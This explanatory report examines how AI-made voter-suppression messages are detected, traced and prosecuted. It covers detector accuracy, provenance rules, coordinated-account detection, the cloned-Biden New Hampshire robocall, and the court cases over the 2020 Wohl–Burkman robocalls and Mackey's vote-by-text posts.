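Researchers often report an audio detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 audio detectors, and nine had rates below 8% on a standard laboratory collection. On clips of public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages, all 11 had rates between 40% and 50%. Three detectors examined by language had rates of 35%, 38% and 66% on Spanish, though the Spanish sample was small. According to *AUDDT* (2025), telephone distortion also raises error rates,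 which is a problem for anyone checking a robocall.

The table shows how often detectors correctly identified AI-made material and how often they wrongly flagged other material. The figures for text use a separate threshold for each text length.

| Material | Detector | AI material caught | Genuine material wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of about 7 words (Janga and Zhan) | Binoculars | 11% | 6% |
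| Text of about 150 words (Janga and Zhan) | Binoculars | 59% | 7% |
| Circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | Average of ten image detectors | 28% | 12% |
| Circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | Average of six specialised AI models | 39% | 18% |
| Social media voice clips (Li and colleagues) | 11 audio detectors | 50–60% | 40–50% |

Paid detection tools tend to do better than free ones. The best commercial audio detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) was 89% accurate on recordings that circulated in 2024, though the way the researchers labelled the recordings may have inflated that figure. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that paid tools also outperformed free ones on real political deepfakes, but that all of them struggled. Detecting fake video is no easier, and in *DF26* (2026) several detectors performed near chance on clips from recent generators.

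### What people can tell

People do not reliably recognise AI-made messages. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. In one study, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning. A warning may therefore help, but the study had only 21 participants.

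People did best on voices in that review, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. These results are compatible because noticing that an unfamiliar voice sounds artificial is a different task from noticing that a familiar-sounding voice isn't the real person's. A robocall that uses a politician's voice depends on listeners failing at the second task.

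Truthful AI text may be harder to spot than false AI text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of false AI-written content but only 44.6% of truthful AI-written content. That would help an operator who, like the Internet Research Agency, builds trust with ordinary posts before trying to discourage voting. An office that needs a human opinion might ask someone who writes with AI every day, since *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which such people recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

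### Provenance data and California's law

Provenance data, attached to a file, records how someone made it, including whether they used AI. Under Content Credentials, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, software records the tool, the date and any edits, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check whether the file or the record has changed since. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself that the AI company's own tool can find.

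Ordinary sharing often destroys the signed record, because screenshots do not carry it and many websites remove it from uploaded files. Watermarks survive better, but compression can weaken them. Text watermarks are hard to detect in short messages because, as with other detectors, there is too little text to analyse. Finding provenance data is therefore good evidence that AI made a file, but its absence is almost no evidence that AI did not.

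Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has applied to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are open to the public in the state. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free public tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. The penalty for breaking these rules is $5,000 per violation for each day.

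The Act does not require disclosures in text, so it does not help with an AI-written post or text message. Each company's detection tool recognises only that company's output, so an investigator may have to try several. A match identifies the software but not the user, because the Act forbids the tools to reveal personal information. To find the user, an investigator would have to ask the company for account records, probably with a subpoena. Large platforms do not have to show provenance data to their users until January 2027.

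### Finding coordinated accounts

Investigators look for coordinated operations by comparing accounts. They usually link accounts that unusually often publish the same text, share the same web addresses or post at the same moments, and then look for tight clusters. The method assumes that genuine users normally differ in what they post and when, and *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes this assumption as central.

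In 2016, investigators could look for copied text, such as the headlines that the Internet Research Agency reused, and could use a reverse image search to trace a fake account's photo to its real owner. These signs are weaker now that software can word each message differently in fluent English and generate a face that appears nowhere else. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), grammar errors and simple repetition are obsolete as signs of automation, but a sudden change in an account's writing style can show that someone has sold or automated the account.

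In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested ways of detecting coordinated campaigns. They inserted fictional AI-written campaigns into real messages from Telegram channels about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, so they knew which channels belonged to a campaign. A detector of identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance when each channel had its own wording. A detector of simultaneous posting did well when channels posted within minutes of one another but failed when they posted hours apart. Comparing the meaning of posts worked far better, even between English and Russian, and found all the campaigns that posted often. It did poorly on campaigns that posted rarely, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

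Lowering the detector's threshold to catch a quiet campaign caused many false alarms. At the setting that found 80% of one such campaign's channels, it also flagged about 30% of genuine channels on alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Channels that relayed the same sources were most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Genuine Black or Latino pages that repost one another's stories might face the same problem. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and memes also produce aligned behaviour without manipulation.

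An account's history is harder to disguise. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) recorded each Twitter account's activity as a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses. They cut the string into sessions, measured how much each session differed from the next, and trained software on the pattern of differences. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. Across 32 campaigns, the method had an average F1 score of 0.88 out of 1. F1 combines the share of coordinated accounts that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Methods based on posting times scored 0.76, those based on hashtags 0.56, and those based on shared reposts 0.53. For a campaign run from Ghana and Nigeria, apparently the Twitter side of the network that Facebook removed in 2020, the new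 method scored 0.92.

These scores would be lower in practice. The researchers tested equal numbers of coordinated and ordinary accounts, and their precision and recall imply that the method wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belonged to an operation, the method would catch about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The researchers also trained the software on other accounts from the same test data, so it may be better at extending a network that investigators have partly uncovered than at finding a new one.

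Using AI to write posts does not by itself hide coordination. The same team tested the older methods on 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts. The method based on posting times and the one based on shared reposts both scored 0.99, because the bots kept amplifying one another. The strongest evidence is still in company records of shared logins, devices and payments, which do not depend on how messages are worded. AI companies now hold some of these records too, which allowed OpenAI to act against accounts connected to the Israeli firm STOIC in 2024.

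### Tracing the New Hampshire call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined the sender, describes how investigators found him.

The audio gave little information about the sender. The White House said the next day that the call was fake, so no detector was needed to establish that. Pindrop, a voice security company, concluded that ElevenLabs software had generated the voice, but anyone could use that software through a website.

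The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name and had nothing to do with the call. Phone companies keep records of where each call came from even when the caller ID is false. The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry consortium, used these records to trace the calls to Lingo Telecom, the first provider to carry a number of them. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. On February 7, in response to a subpoena, Life reported that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had made the calls for Steve Kramer, a political consultant.

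Investigators then confirmed Kramer's role with other records. Emails showed that he had sent the script to an acquaintance, who made the recording, and had given Voice Broadcasting the audio, voter list, calling times and caller ID. Payment records showed that Kramer's father had sent the acquaintance $150. The acquaintance spoke to the press on February 23, and three days later Kramer publicly took responsibility. The FCC fined him $6 million, though a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

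An acquaintance said in a court declaration that Kramer had claimed nobody could trace the call because of the false number. Investigators took 17 days to get his name, and by then the primary had been over for two weeks. The tracing worked because the companies involved were American and answered subpoenas. A sender who hired a company abroad would be harder to trace.

### Messages that outsiders cannot see

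The New Hampshire call came to light quickly because recipients rang the number on their screens. The former party chair got the first such call at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the robocalls were due to start, and had received 11 by about 8 p.m. in response to 9,581 robocalls.

Researchers could not have found the robocall by searching online, because phone calls and texts leave no public copy. Phone companies record where a call came from but generally not what the caller said. In an encrypted group chat, even the company that runs the app cannot read the messages, so outsiders learn of a message only if a member shares it. Ads are easier to find because Meta and Google publish libraries of political ads, but an advertiser may keep an ad out of the library by not declaring it political. People outside the target audience will not see the ad in their feeds either, so researchers studying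 the 2016 election asked volunteers to install a tool that recorded what they saw.

Election offices depend on recipients to report AI-made suppression messages. People who distrust officials may be less willing to report them, so offices could receive the fewest reports from the communities that senders target most. Local groups that people already trust may hear about a message earlier than the offices do.

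### Closed government units and data tools

In 2024 and 2025 the US government closed or cut back most of its units that tracked foreign influence, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that many journalists and researchers used to follow posts on its platforms.

| Unit or tool | What it did | When it ended | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracked foreign propaganda, mainly abroad | December 2024, when Congress let its authority lapse; a successor office closed in April 2025 | Republican critics accused it of helping to censor Americans; Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeated the charge and cited the cost |
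| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert foreign operations and shared leads with platforms | February 2025 | Attorney General Pam Bondi wanted to free resources and end the risk of "weaponization" |
| Election misinformation work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helped state officials to answer false claims about voting | Staff went on leave in February 2025 | The agency was reviewing its election work |
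| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combined the intelligence agencies' findings on foreign influence | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced its closure as a separate centre in August 2025 | Gabbard considered it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |
| CrowdTangle, Meta | Let users search public Facebook and Instagram posts and see which were spreading | August 2024 | Meta said that it gave an incomplete picture and that a new tool was better |

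The censorship complaint was about officials contacting social media companies over posts the officials considered false. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a case about such contacts had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

The main loss from the closures is probably the ability to name a foreign sender before an election. On November 1, 2024, four days before the vote, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly announced that Russian operatives had made a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia. Intelligence agencies can still investigate such a video, but the units that did most to combine their findings and share them with platforms and the public have closed. The closures matter less for domestic robocalls, because the New Hampshire investigators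 worked through the FCC, state attorneys general, the Justice Department and the phone industry.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with its Content Library, which also shows how many views a post received. But researchers must apply for access, and Meta limits it to academic and nonprofit institutions, which excludes most newsrooms. X, formerly Twitter, had already ended free access for researchers in 2023, and studies of the platform have relied on old data since then. Dawkins and colleagues took their human-written posts from before March 2022, and Ariyarathne and colleagues used Twitter data from before the 2023 name change. Outsiders therefore have no easy way to check whether methods that worked on Twitter still find coordinated accounts on X.

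## Taking threats against voters to court: the 2020 robocalls

Investigators had to trace the sender of the New Hampshire call, but an earlier robocall displayed its sender's name on recipients' phones. On August 26, 2020, Jack Burkman, a Washington lobbyist, and Jacob Wohl, a political operative in his early twenties, had a recorded message sent to 85,307 numbers in several states, nearly 12,000 of them in Detroit. In the recording, a woman claimed that voting by mail would expose people to police, debt collectors and mandatory vaccination.

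The case shows how courts handle a threat against voters when the evidence is unusually good, since nobody had to trace the senders and their emails survived. Four authorities dealt with the two men, each on a different legal ground. A federal judge acted six days before the election, but the last criminal sentence came more than five years after the call.

### A plan that cost about $1,250

The federal court's 2023 decision, reproduced in FindLaw's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl*, traces the plan to January 2019, when Wohl was seeking money for a "political intelligence" organisation. It aimed, among other things, to lower turnout among groups that tend to vote Democratic, including Black voters. Wohl proposed building left-wing pages with large followings and using them to tell followers not to vote. The Internet Research Agency had done much the same in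 2016. The Washington Post exposed the scheme in June 2019, more than a year before the robocall.

In the summer of 2020 the two men chose a simpler method, robocalls. Wohl wrote that they had to "HIJACK this boring election". Burkman's firm sent a $1,000 cheque to Message Communications, a California robocall company, and Wohl hired a Black voice actress through Craigslist for about $250. The total was about $1,250, or roughly 1.5 cents per phone number. A voice clone would have saved them the actress's fee, a fifth of that small budget.

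Wohl suggested sending the call to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities, including Detroit, Philadelphia and Cleveland. The final list also included Minneapolis, Chicago, Pittsburgh, New York and Arlington, Virginia. Wohl and Burkman told the federal court that they did not know how to aim a robocall at a demographic group. In the emergency order that followed, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl*, Judge Marrero (2020) did not believe them, reasoning that American neighbourhoods are segregated enough that callers can target a racial group by choosing an area. A few hours after the calls went out, Burkman told Wohl that he loved getting "angry black call backs".

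### How the claims drew on distrust

The speaker posed as a member of a civil rights organisation. Her name resembled one that news outlets had mistakenly given to the mother of Breonna Taylor, a Black woman whom police shot and killed in Louisville in 2020. Marrero thought the name was probably meant to make the message seem legitimate. The script also referred to "the man", which a Detroit judge said the city's mostly Black residents would take to mean the white man.

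Each claim tied mail voting to something people in these neighbourhoods already had reason to fear. Nancy Hart, a journalist who covers the Black community around Pittsburgh, received the call and recognised that it played on fears of police, predatory debt collectors and government-mandated medical programmes. The pandemic made the message more harmful, because a voter who believed it had to choose between risking infection at a polling place and not voting.

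The claims were false, but states do make some voter records available, so an election office that answered "voter records are private" would also have been wrong. Marrero pointed out that these records come from registration, so a person who votes by mail is no more exposed than a person who votes at a polling place. Michigan's voter file does record whether someone voted by mail. But Khyla Craine, a senior official in the Michigan Department of State, testified that she knew of no police force, credit card company or public health agency that had ever used the file in the ways the call described. Such organisations have better databases.

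Recipients reacted in different ways. Derrick Thomas, a retired Detroit firefighter, tried to report the call to the city's election commission but could not reach a person, so he rang a radio station. State investigators found him through the resulting interview. Thomas voted by mail anyway. Gene Steinberg, a New York voter with an old conviction for a nonviolent offence, had planned to vote by mail but went to the polls instead. After moving house, Steinberg asked to be removed from the voter roll so that nobody could use the information for intimidation. Andrea Sferes, who had medical debt, found the call "highly persuasive".

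Steinberg and Sferes were plaintiffs in the lawsuit, so they are not a representative sample of those who got the call, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on turnout. The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, a nonprofit that encourages voting, diverted between $10,000 and $20,000 of staff time and technology to countering the call, at least eight times what the call cost. Its Detroit workers had been helping residents complete the census.

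### The emergency order and the corrective calls

The table lists the four proceedings. Only the New York suit produced a result before the election.

| Proceeding | Legal ground | Result | Time since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civil suit, New York | Section 11(b), the Ku Klux Klan Act and other civil rights laws | Emergency order, October 2020 | 9 weeks |
| | | Ruling on liability, March 2023 | 2 years 6 months |
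| | | Settlement, April 2024 | 3 years 7 months |
| Ohio prosecution | Telecommunications fraud | Guilty pleas, October 2022 | 2 years 2 months |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Recorded calls to mobile phones without consent | $5,134,500 fine, June 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| Michigan prosecution | State election law, conspiracy and computer crime | One year's probation, December 2025 | 5 years 3 months |

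The coalition and eight voters sued on October 16, 2020 and asked for an emergency order on October 22. At a hearing four days later, Wohl and Burkman appeared without a lawyer and admitted that they had prepared the message and had it sent. They had denied this to reporters in August, and Burkman had suggested that a group linked to the financier George Soros was trying to embarrass them.

Marrero granted the order on October 28. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represented the plaintiffs, it barred the two men from sending more robocalls, texts or similar mass messages before election day. It also required them to tell everyone who had received the call that it was false and illegal.

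*Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (Federal Judicial Center, 2023) recounts that it took several days to get the men to comply. The judge wanted proof by 5 p.m. on October 29, but their lawyer sent a letter about difficulties arising from the criminal cases. One problem was that Michigan had charged the men at the start of October, and their bail terms barred them from making any robocalls until November 4, so the federal order required calls that a state court had prohibited. After two hearings on October 30, they hired a calling service and reported by letter that it had finished. Marrero (2020) found that the letter lacked the information needed to tell whether they had complied.

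The corrective calls went to the 29,117 numbers where the first call had reached a person or a message service, according to the Daily Herald. About a third of the first calls therefore appear to have got through, so the usually reported figure of 85,307 calls overstates how many people could have heard the message. A court might want the senders to make the correction because they and their calling company know which numbers the first call reached.

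People who got the corrective call had just heard one alarming recorded call about voting, and may have had no more reason to trust the second. A court could instead order the calling company to hand over its list of recipients, so that the election office or a local group they know could contact them. No one appears to have tested whether recipients listened to the corrective calls or believed them.

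### What Section 11(b) and the Ku Klux Klan Act require

Section 11(b)'s ban on intimidating, threatening or coercing voters also protects people who urge or help others to vote. The ban covers attempts, so plaintiffs do not have to find a voter who stayed home. That would be difficult when people like Thomas vote anyway.

The test is how a reasonable voter would take the message. Marrero concluded that the false statements would have "a substantial intimidating effect" on such voters, although nobody had threatened violence and the harm would have come from police and debt collectors. By that reading, a sender can violate Section 11(b) by warning of harm that somebody else will do.

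The wording of Section 11(b) does not require proof that the sender meant to frighten anyone. The Civil Rights Act of 1957 forbids intimidation "for the purpose of" interfering with the right to vote, but Congress left those words out of Section 11(b) in 1965. The Justice Department relied on this reading in its case over the 1990 postcards. A federal judge in Virginia accepted it in 2018, when voters sued the Public Interest Legal Foundation for naming them in reports that accused registered voters of not being citizens. In the robocall case, the emails would probably have proved intent anyway, but most plaintiffs will not have the sender's emails.

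The Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which Congress passed to protect newly freed Black citizens who faced threats and violence when they tried to vote, requires more. A plaintiff has to show that two or more people conspired to use force, intimidation or threats to stop an eligible voter from supporting a candidate in a federal election. At least one of them must then have acted on the plan, and someone must have suffered an injury or lost a right as a result. Intent matters because people cannot conspire without a shared aim. The Act also does not reach a sender who works alone. This gap could matter more as generative AI lets one person write a script and produce a voice without hiring anyone.

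The Klan Act expressly lets an injured person sue for damages. Under the Voting Rights Act, the US attorney general may ask a court to stop intimidation, and judges have also let private plaintiffs bring Section 11(b) claims. The plaintiffs in the New York case included people who had received the call; the coalition, which had spent money on responding to it; and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who joined in May 2021. The federal government did not sue, but the Justice Department filed a statement of interest under Section 11(b), according to its *Natl Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (2022). Voters later used the same section to sue the people behind the cloned Biden voice.

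On March 8, 2023, the judge ruled for the plaintiffs on every claim without a trial, leaving only the remedy for a jury to decide. The parties settled before that happened. Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* explains that the men agreed to pay $393,000. The "up to $1.25 million" in news reports is what they would owe if they missed payments. For eight years they also may not send threatening or false mass messages about elections, and they need the plaintiffs' agreement before sending any unsolicited ones, according to Style Magazine's *Individuals Behind Robocalls to Intimidate Black Voters Agree to Pay*.

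Section 11(b) claims can also fail. In Georgia, plaintiffs sued True the Vote, a conservative group that had organised mass challenges to voters' eligibility before the Senate runoffs of January 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2024) expressed concern about the group's actions but ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved a violation. The challenges went to county officials, whereas Wohl and Burkman phoned voters directly, so messages to voters are probably easier to challenge under Section 11(b) than most other tactics.

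### Fraud and unwanted calls

Ohio prosecutors and the FCC did not need to prove that the call was a threat. In Ohio, both men pleaded guilty to one count of telecommunications fraud. A judge in Cleveland gave them two years' probation, six months with an ankle monitor, a $2,500 fine each and 500 hours registering voters in Washington, D.C., according to Michigan Public's *They ran a voter suppression scheme. Now they're sentenced to register voters*. Wohl expressed "absolute regret and shame".

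The FCC relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which bans recorded calls to mobile phones without the owner's consent. Its case covered 1,141 calls made on August 26 and September 14, 2020, and the fine came to $4,500 per call. According to The Desk (2023), the men argued that they had a right to send political messages and that they had not dialled the numbers themselves. The FCC (2023) unanimously rejected both arguments.

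This law is easy to apply because the content of the call hardly matters. A truthful recorded reminder to vote would have broken the same rule, so the fine did not establish that the message was false or threatening. The fine covered little more than 1% of the calls. The men had 30 days to pay, and it is unclear whether they have.

### The free-speech defence in Michigan

Michigan prosecutors used an election law whose earliest version dates from 1846. It forbids anyone to influence or deter a voter by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device". Wohl and Burkman argued that the First Amendment protected the call and that the law was too vague and broad. Their challenge took more than four years and changed what the law means.

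In *People v Burkman* (June 2024), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court first decided that the call was not a "menace". A menace need not involve physical force, but the listener must reasonably believe that the speaker will carry out the threat or cause someone else to do it. Wohl and Burkman did not control the police, the card companies or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency named in the call.

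The majority also ruled that the call was not a "true threat", a kind of speech the First Amendment does not protect. The US Supreme Court has described true threats as threats of unlawful violence, and the Michigan justices feared that a wider definition would make people afraid to speak. They were not persuaded by Marrero's view that true threats can include other kinds of harm, and noted that no appeals court had reviewed it.

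This disagreement affects most of the threatening messages described so far. False warnings about arrest rarely come from police officers, but a voter who believes one does not care whether the sender controls the police, which is a good reason to treat such warnings as intimidation. But if any frightening warning about what a third party might do were a threat, a civil liberties group that truthfully told immigrants about officers near a polling place might have to defend itself in court. Whether the warning is false, and whether the sender knows it, would separate the two cases.

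Prosecutors also argued that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime, which the Michigan Court of Appeals had accepted in 2022. The Michigan Supreme Court found this argument circular because the only crime alleged was the speech itself. If the argument worked, a legislature could remove protection from any speech by making it a crime.

That left "other corrupt means or device". The majority read the phrase as covering any "depraved or immoral" way of deterring or influencing a voter, and thought the robocall could qualify. But so could a false post about a candidate, which the First Amendment generally protects. To save the law, the majority narrowed it. When a charge rests only on speech, and no exception to the First Amendment applies, prosecutors now have to prove three things:

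1. The speech was intentionally false.
2. It related to voting requirements or procedures.
3. The speaker was trying to deter or influence someone's vote.

In support, the majority cited a footnote in a 2018 US Supreme Court opinion accepting that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. This turned a case about intimidation into one about deception about voting procedures.

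Two of the seven justices would have dismissed the charges. Justice Brian Zahra argued that "corrupt means" should cover only people who promise or threaten to do something to the voter, because the phrase follows "bribery" and "menace" in the law. He thought the majority had read the law so broadly that it became unconstitutional, then invented a test to save it. The majority replied that under Zahra's reading, someone could legally send a robocall falsely announcing that the polls would stay open three hours longer.

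The case then went back to the Court of Appeals, where Letica (2024), writing for the majority in *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman*, applied the new test. The defendants argued that "intentionally false" meant provably false, but Letica held that the test was whether they knew the claims were untrue, and that there was enough evidence for a jury to decide this. The men had written about hijacking the election and had lied to reporters about the call, and nothing suggested that the events it predicted had ever happened.

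The defendants also argued that the call concerned the consequences of voting, not the procedure. Letica answered that voting by mail is a procedure and that the call tied those consequences only to voting by mail. A false claim about the consequences of voting for a particular candidate would be different, because it would concern the choice of candidate and not the method of voting. Redford (2024) dissented in part in *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman*.

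It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. A false announcement that immigration officers will be waiting at polling places might count, since voting in person is also a procedure, but it is further from the rules of voting than a claim about what happens to a mail voter's data. Either way, someone who believes the rumour and passes it on would not be guilty.

The state's highest court refused another appeal in June 2025. In August the men pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. The four counts carried maximum terms of five or seven years, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Plead to Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). On December 1 they received one year's probation. They had reached the agreement with the judge, and prosecutors took no part in it, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for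 Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

The same statement says the Court of Appeals had ruled that the alleged conduct would not be protected speech, but the judges found only probable cause. That is enough to hold a trial but far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Because of the pleas, no jury has applied the three-part test to the call.

### The Orange County letter of 2006

An earlier case led to prison, though not for intimidating voters. In October 2006, about 14,000 registered voters in Orange County, California, received a letter in Spanish. Most were foreign-born Democrats with Hispanic surnames. The letter falsely warned that immigrants who voted could face jail or deportation, although naturalised citizens have the same right to vote as anyone else. The signature was invented, but investigators traced the letter to the campaign of Tan Nguyen, a Republican running for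 Congress against the Democratic incumbent, Loretta Sanchez.

The letter and the robocall both combined a false statement about voting with the prospect of punishment by the authorities, and both targeted people by ethnicity or neighbourhood. But federal prosecutors charged Nguyen with obstruction of justice, for misleading the state investigators looking into the letter. The first jury could not agree. A second convicted him in December 2010, and he was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

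Nguyen appealed, arguing in part that investigators had lacked a proper basis for their search. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected that argument and held that intimidation under California's election law can work through manipulation and suggestion as well as force. This view is closer to Marrero's than to the Michigan justices'.

Obstruction was easier to prove because the jury did not have to decide whether the letter was a threat or whether the First Amendment protected it. Wohl and Burkman also lied about what they had done, but to reporters, which is not a crime, and they then told the truth in court. Careful records of what suspects tell investigators are therefore useful to prosecutors.

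### Speed, penalty and deterrence

In New York the judge ruled six days after the plaintiffs asked for an emergency order. Most of the delay came earlier. The coalition's Detroit staff knew about the call on the day it went out, but the lawsuit was filed 51 days later. Courts can rule even faster. On election day in 2004, a federal judge in South Dakota issued an order after Republican poll watchers had followed Native American voters and written down their licence plates. The Protect Democracy Project, an advocacy group, submitted that order as a precedent in the Michigan case. Lawyers could save weeks by drafting a complaint and agreeing on the plaintiffs before the election.

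A court order still can do little about a message that arrives on the last weekend before an election. In Detroit, Thomas's radio interview and the coalition's phone calls were available long before the corrective calls. Although the criminal cases ended slowly, the Michigan bail terms stopped the men from making robocalls about three weeks before the federal order did.

The $393,000 settlement was more than 300 times what the men spent on the call, and the FCC fine, if they pay it, will be about 4,000 times what they spent. Neither man went to prison, but both spent years in litigation, which may be a punishment in itself, though much of the delay came from their own appeals.

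It is hard to say whether any of this deters others, because nobody can count the calls people decided not to make. One discouraging example is Steve Kramer, who sent the cloned Biden call in January 2024, ten months after the New York ruling and seven months after the FCC fine. Kramer reportedly thought nobody could trace it. If so, a bigger fine would have made little difference, because penalties deter only people who expect to be caught. Wohl and Burkman had put Burkman's own number on their call, which few senders are likely to do again.

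New York's attorney general also sued Message Communications, the company that placed the 2020 calls. In June 2022 the company accepted a court-approved agreement governing its robocalls. Calling companies are easier to find than their customers and have a business to protect, so holding them responsible for what they send gives them a reason to listen to a recording before dialling 85,000 numbers.

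## Taking deception to court: the vote-by-text posts and the cloned Biden voice

Wohl and Burkman tried to frighten voters and planned the call together in emails that survived. Courts have had more trouble with people who mislead voters without openly threatening them, especially when they may have acted alone. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images on Twitter that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, and an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025. In 2024 Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice. A jury acquitted him, but federal regulators fined him $6 million and he lost a civil lawsuit.

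Neither man denied sending the messages. They disputed what they had meant by them and which laws applied.

### The vote-by-text posts

Mackey began posting on Twitter in 2014 as "Ricky Vaughn", Charlie Sheen's character in the baseball film *Major League*. His account picture showed the character in a "Make America Great Again" cap, and by September 2016 he had 51,000 followers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Mackey* (2025) gives the fullest account of what he did next. On November 1, a week before the election, he posted an image that gave Clinton's supporters a five-digit number to text in order to vote. Shortly after midnight he posted a similar image in Spanish, and on November 2 he reposted a third from another user.

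Twitter user Robert McNees reported the first image within an hour. Twitter decided that the image broke no rules, then reversed its decision after news organisations covered the story. It removed the posts and suspended Mackey's account on November 2.

About 5,000 people texted the number. That figure does not measure Mackey's reach, because similar images with the same number were circulating on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Some people may also have texted out of curiosity.

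The Clinton campaign had noticed such images on 4chan before Mackey posted his. On October 29 it contacted the company that supplied its texting software, which contacted iVision Mobile, the company that controlled the number. By November 2 iVision was sending an automatic reply explaining that the ads had nothing to do with the campaign. About 98% of the people who texted the number received it, and roughly 100 did not. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

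The reply went only to people who had acted on the false message, so it was a far better targeted correction than a press release. An election office that finds a working phone number in a false message could ask the number's owner to send a similar reply with the real voting rules.

### The intended audience

Prosecutors said the posts were meant to trick Clinton's supporters out of voting. Their evidence about race was indirect. Mackey had professed racist views around that time, expected a close election and thought minority turnout might decide it. In a private chat group he belonged to in September 2016, one member shared a fake ad about voting through social media in Britain's EU referendum and asked whether the group could make one for Clinton. Another replied that minorities had fallen for it. Mackey denied seeing the exchange.

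The posts depended on people trusting an offer that appeared to come from Clinton's side. They contained no threat and did not use group-specific distrust as the 1990 postcards and the 2020 robocall did. The Spanish version suggests an interest in Latino voters, but the appeals court did not decide whether Mackey meant to single them out.

### The prosecutors' case and the satire defence

In January 2021, more than four years after the posts, federal prosecutors charged Mackey under Section 241, which makes it a crime to conspire to injure, oppress, threaten or intimidate people in the exercise of their rights. The law covers only conspiracies, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey had agreed with others to stop people from voting.

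They relied on private Twitter groups where Trump supporters discussed how to spread their posts. On October 29 and 30, 2016, members of a group called the "War Room" posted 12 messages about fake voting instructions. In some, they discussed how to keep Trump's supporters from believing the instructions and staying home. One member, known at trial as "Microchip", pleaded guilty under Section 241 and testified for the prosecution. He said he had hoped Clinton's voters would vote incorrectly, and that the members had "kind of like a silent agreement".

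Mackey belonged to the War Room but posted nothing in it during the two weeks before his first image. Prosecutors argued that he habitually read the group's messages silently and then posted on the same subject. They pointed to 39 posts he wrote in late October on another theme the group was promoting.

Mackey testified that he had muted the group, which produced more than 600 messages a day, and had found the images on 4chan. He said he had meant them to rile the media and distract the Clinton campaign, and had assumed people knew they could not vote from home.

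The satire defence has some support. Anyone who saw the original posts also saw the Trump cap, and the image Mackey reposted came with a pro-Trump hashtag, which makes little sense in a serious attempt to fool Clinton's supporters. But Mackey had added hashtags her supporters used, and someone who received a copy of the image without the post would not have seen the cap. The 5,000 texts also suggest that not everyone took voting by text as an obvious joke, though nobody knows how many senders believed it.

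The jurors repeatedly told the judge that they had not agreed, and she urged them to keep trying. They convicted Mackey on March 31, 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to seven months in prison.

### Why the appeals court overturned the conviction

On July 9, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal, which rules out a new trial on the charge. The judges found that prosecutors had not proved he joined a conspiracy. They did not find that the posts were harmless or that he had been joking.

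Both sides accepted that posting the images alone would not have broken Section 241, even if Mackey had meant to stop people from voting. The court therefore looked for evidence of an agreement. It found no evidence that he had helped plan the scheme, since he had left two of the three relevant groups by early October and had written nothing about it in the third. Prosecutors had also not shown that he had read the plan. Group members had posted the 12 messages among hundreds of others, in two bursts lasting one minute and 20 minutes.

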